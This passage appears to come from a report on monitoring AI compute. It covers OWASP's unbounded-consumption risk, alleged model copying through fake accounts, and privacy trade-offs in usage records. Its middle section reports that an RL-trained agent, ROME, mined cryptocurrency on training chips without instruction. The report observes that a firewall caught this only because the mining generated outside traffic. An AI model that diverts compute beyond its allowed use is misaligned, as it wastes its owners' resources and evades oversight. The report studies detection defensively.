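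A small percentage of a frontier developer's compute can still be a large amount. For example, 5% of a million H100-equivalents could do about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is more than California's threshold for a frontier model. Yet 5% is less than the 7% listed as idle in Dean and Larsen's example splits, so the company would need to know what its supposedly idle chips were doing.

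OWASP, a software security nonprofit, treats excessive use itself as a security risk. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users make excessive and uncontrolled requests to a language model. Attackers can exploit this to make a service unavailable or to run up its owner's bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". A thief who rents 100 H100s for two days on somebody else's account costs the owner $7,200 to $14,400 at the prices assumed earlier. OWASP recommends quotas for each user, time limits on demanding requests, and monitoring for unusual patterns.

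The category ranked tenth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks. It is sixth in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for the new edition.

Unbounded consumption also covers attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Morales, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing this to Claude between April and June 2026, through 28.8 million exchanges on 25,000 fake accounts. If the allegation is right, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, which would be normal for a busy user over several weeks. A quota on each account might therefore have missed the copying, which would be easier to find by comparing accounts.

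### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In a rare documented case, also at Alibaba, an AI system itself caused the unusual usage. Researchers there were using reinforcement learning to train an agent called ROME, which could run code and use other software. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper, reports that the agent used some of the chips assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks did not require it.

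The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of suspicious network traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the actions itself.

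Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions on the model and creating training data on safe behaviour.

According to the paper, the training curves did not give the first signal. A compute meter might not have helped much either. Training already keeps chips busy, so an agent that diverts some of them may leave total use almost unchanged while the training slows down. The firewall detected the mining because mining requires outside traffic. An agent that diverted chips to something with no outside traffic would have been harder to find.

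The case is good evidence that an agent in training can misuse compute without being told to, and weaker evidence about why it does so. The researchers describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning combined with free use of tools, but matching alerts to logs establishes only what the agent did. The account also comes from the team that ran the training. The investigation worked because the team had kept reliably timestamped records of network alerts, training episodes and the agent's actions. With the alerts alone, it might have kept looking for an outside attacker.

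### What usage cannot show

Measurements of compute don't show what the compute is used for. The freight company's quarterly retraining takes about six hours on one H100. Someone could train a model of the same size to write fraudulent invoices in the same amount of time, and the bill, power use and network traffic could all look the same.

Some harmful work also needs very little compute. In AISI's tests, an average hacking attempt at the highest token limit cost about $10, which a cloud provider would not notice on a customer's bill. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers it uncertain whether dangerous uses of a model take enough inference to stand out, or will continue to. Monitoring compute is therefore better suited to finding large undeclared training runs than misuse of a finished model. To find misuse, somebody has to examine the requests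 themselves, which is much more intrusive.

Compute records can be intrusive too. Billing data shows when a customer starts a large training run and roughly how big it is. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and also develop models that compete with Claude, so they have a commercial interest in that information. Pooling records among providers would catch customers who split their work across several of them, but would also give the information to more competitors. A regulator could reduce this risk by collecting the totals itself and telling providers only which customers need a closer look.

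Privacy also depends on how detailed the measurements are. Rahman and Tajdari describe their sensor readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or model parameters. Much faster measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed a model's structure and even users' text. A slow meter on a whole building is much less likely to expose these, which is a reason to prefer it if it remains accurate outside simulations.

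Heim and colleagues recommend identity checks for customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, since a usage record is of little use if nobody knows who the customer is. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has argued that such checks conflict with privacy rules. The conflict is smaller if the checks apply only to the few customers who rent that many chips.

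Some chips have a protected mode that could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as how much compute it used, without showing the provider anything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024, but nobody had yet fully tested it in commercial use.
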